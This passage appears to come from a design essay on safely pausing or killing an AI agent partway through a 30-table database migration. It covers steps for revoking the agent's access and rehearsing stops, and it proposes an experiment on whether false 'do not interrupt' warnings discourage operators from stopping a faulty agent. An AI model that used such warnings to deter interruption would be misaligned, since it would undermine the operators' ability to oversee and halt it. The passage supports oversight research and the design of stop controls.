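Much of what makes the migration safe to stop happens before it starts. The company keeps the old tables in use until all 30 new ones have passed their checks, so the sales program can still read customer records no matter when the agent stops. It also records new orders separately and holds back all emails to customers. The agent copies each table in its own transaction because a single transaction for all 30, though simpler to undo, could block other programs for hours and take a long time to reverse.

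When the operator notices the odd totals during table 14, the control would work as follows:

1. The operator presses "Pause" once, on a computer or phone. There is no delay or request for confirmation.
2. The surrounding program immediately displays "Pause received" and stops passing the agent's commands to the database.
3. The program reverses the unfinished work on table 14. If this takes more than 30 seconds, it cuts the agent's connection and leaves the database to complete the reversal.
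4. The program suspends the agent's password and scheduled jobs, blocks automatic restarts, and saves the agent's state and logs. It displays "Stopped" only after the database confirms that no writes are in progress.
5. The operator compares the old and new tables. The screen lists anything the program can't reverse, such as a message that the agent sent before the company began holding emails back.
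6. The operator chooses whether to continue, redo some tables or end the migration. If the agent continues, the program gives it a new password and a record of completed actions, so that it doesn't repeat them.

A separate "Kill" button would skip the controlled part of the third step and cut the connection at once. Operators would use it when the agent is deleting records or the pause doesn't work. The company should rehearse using both buttons on a copy of the database, to find faults and to let operators see what a stop does.

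With this design, the warning "Do not interrupt: data may be lost" would usually be false, and an operator who had rehearsed would have good reason to doubt it. Nobody appears to have tested whether that reason is enough to overcome a habit of obeying such warnings. The experiment proposed earlier could test this by giving half the participants a stop control they have already seen safely undo a migration. If the warning still made those participants much less likely to stop a faulty agent, a safer stop control would not be enough by itself.
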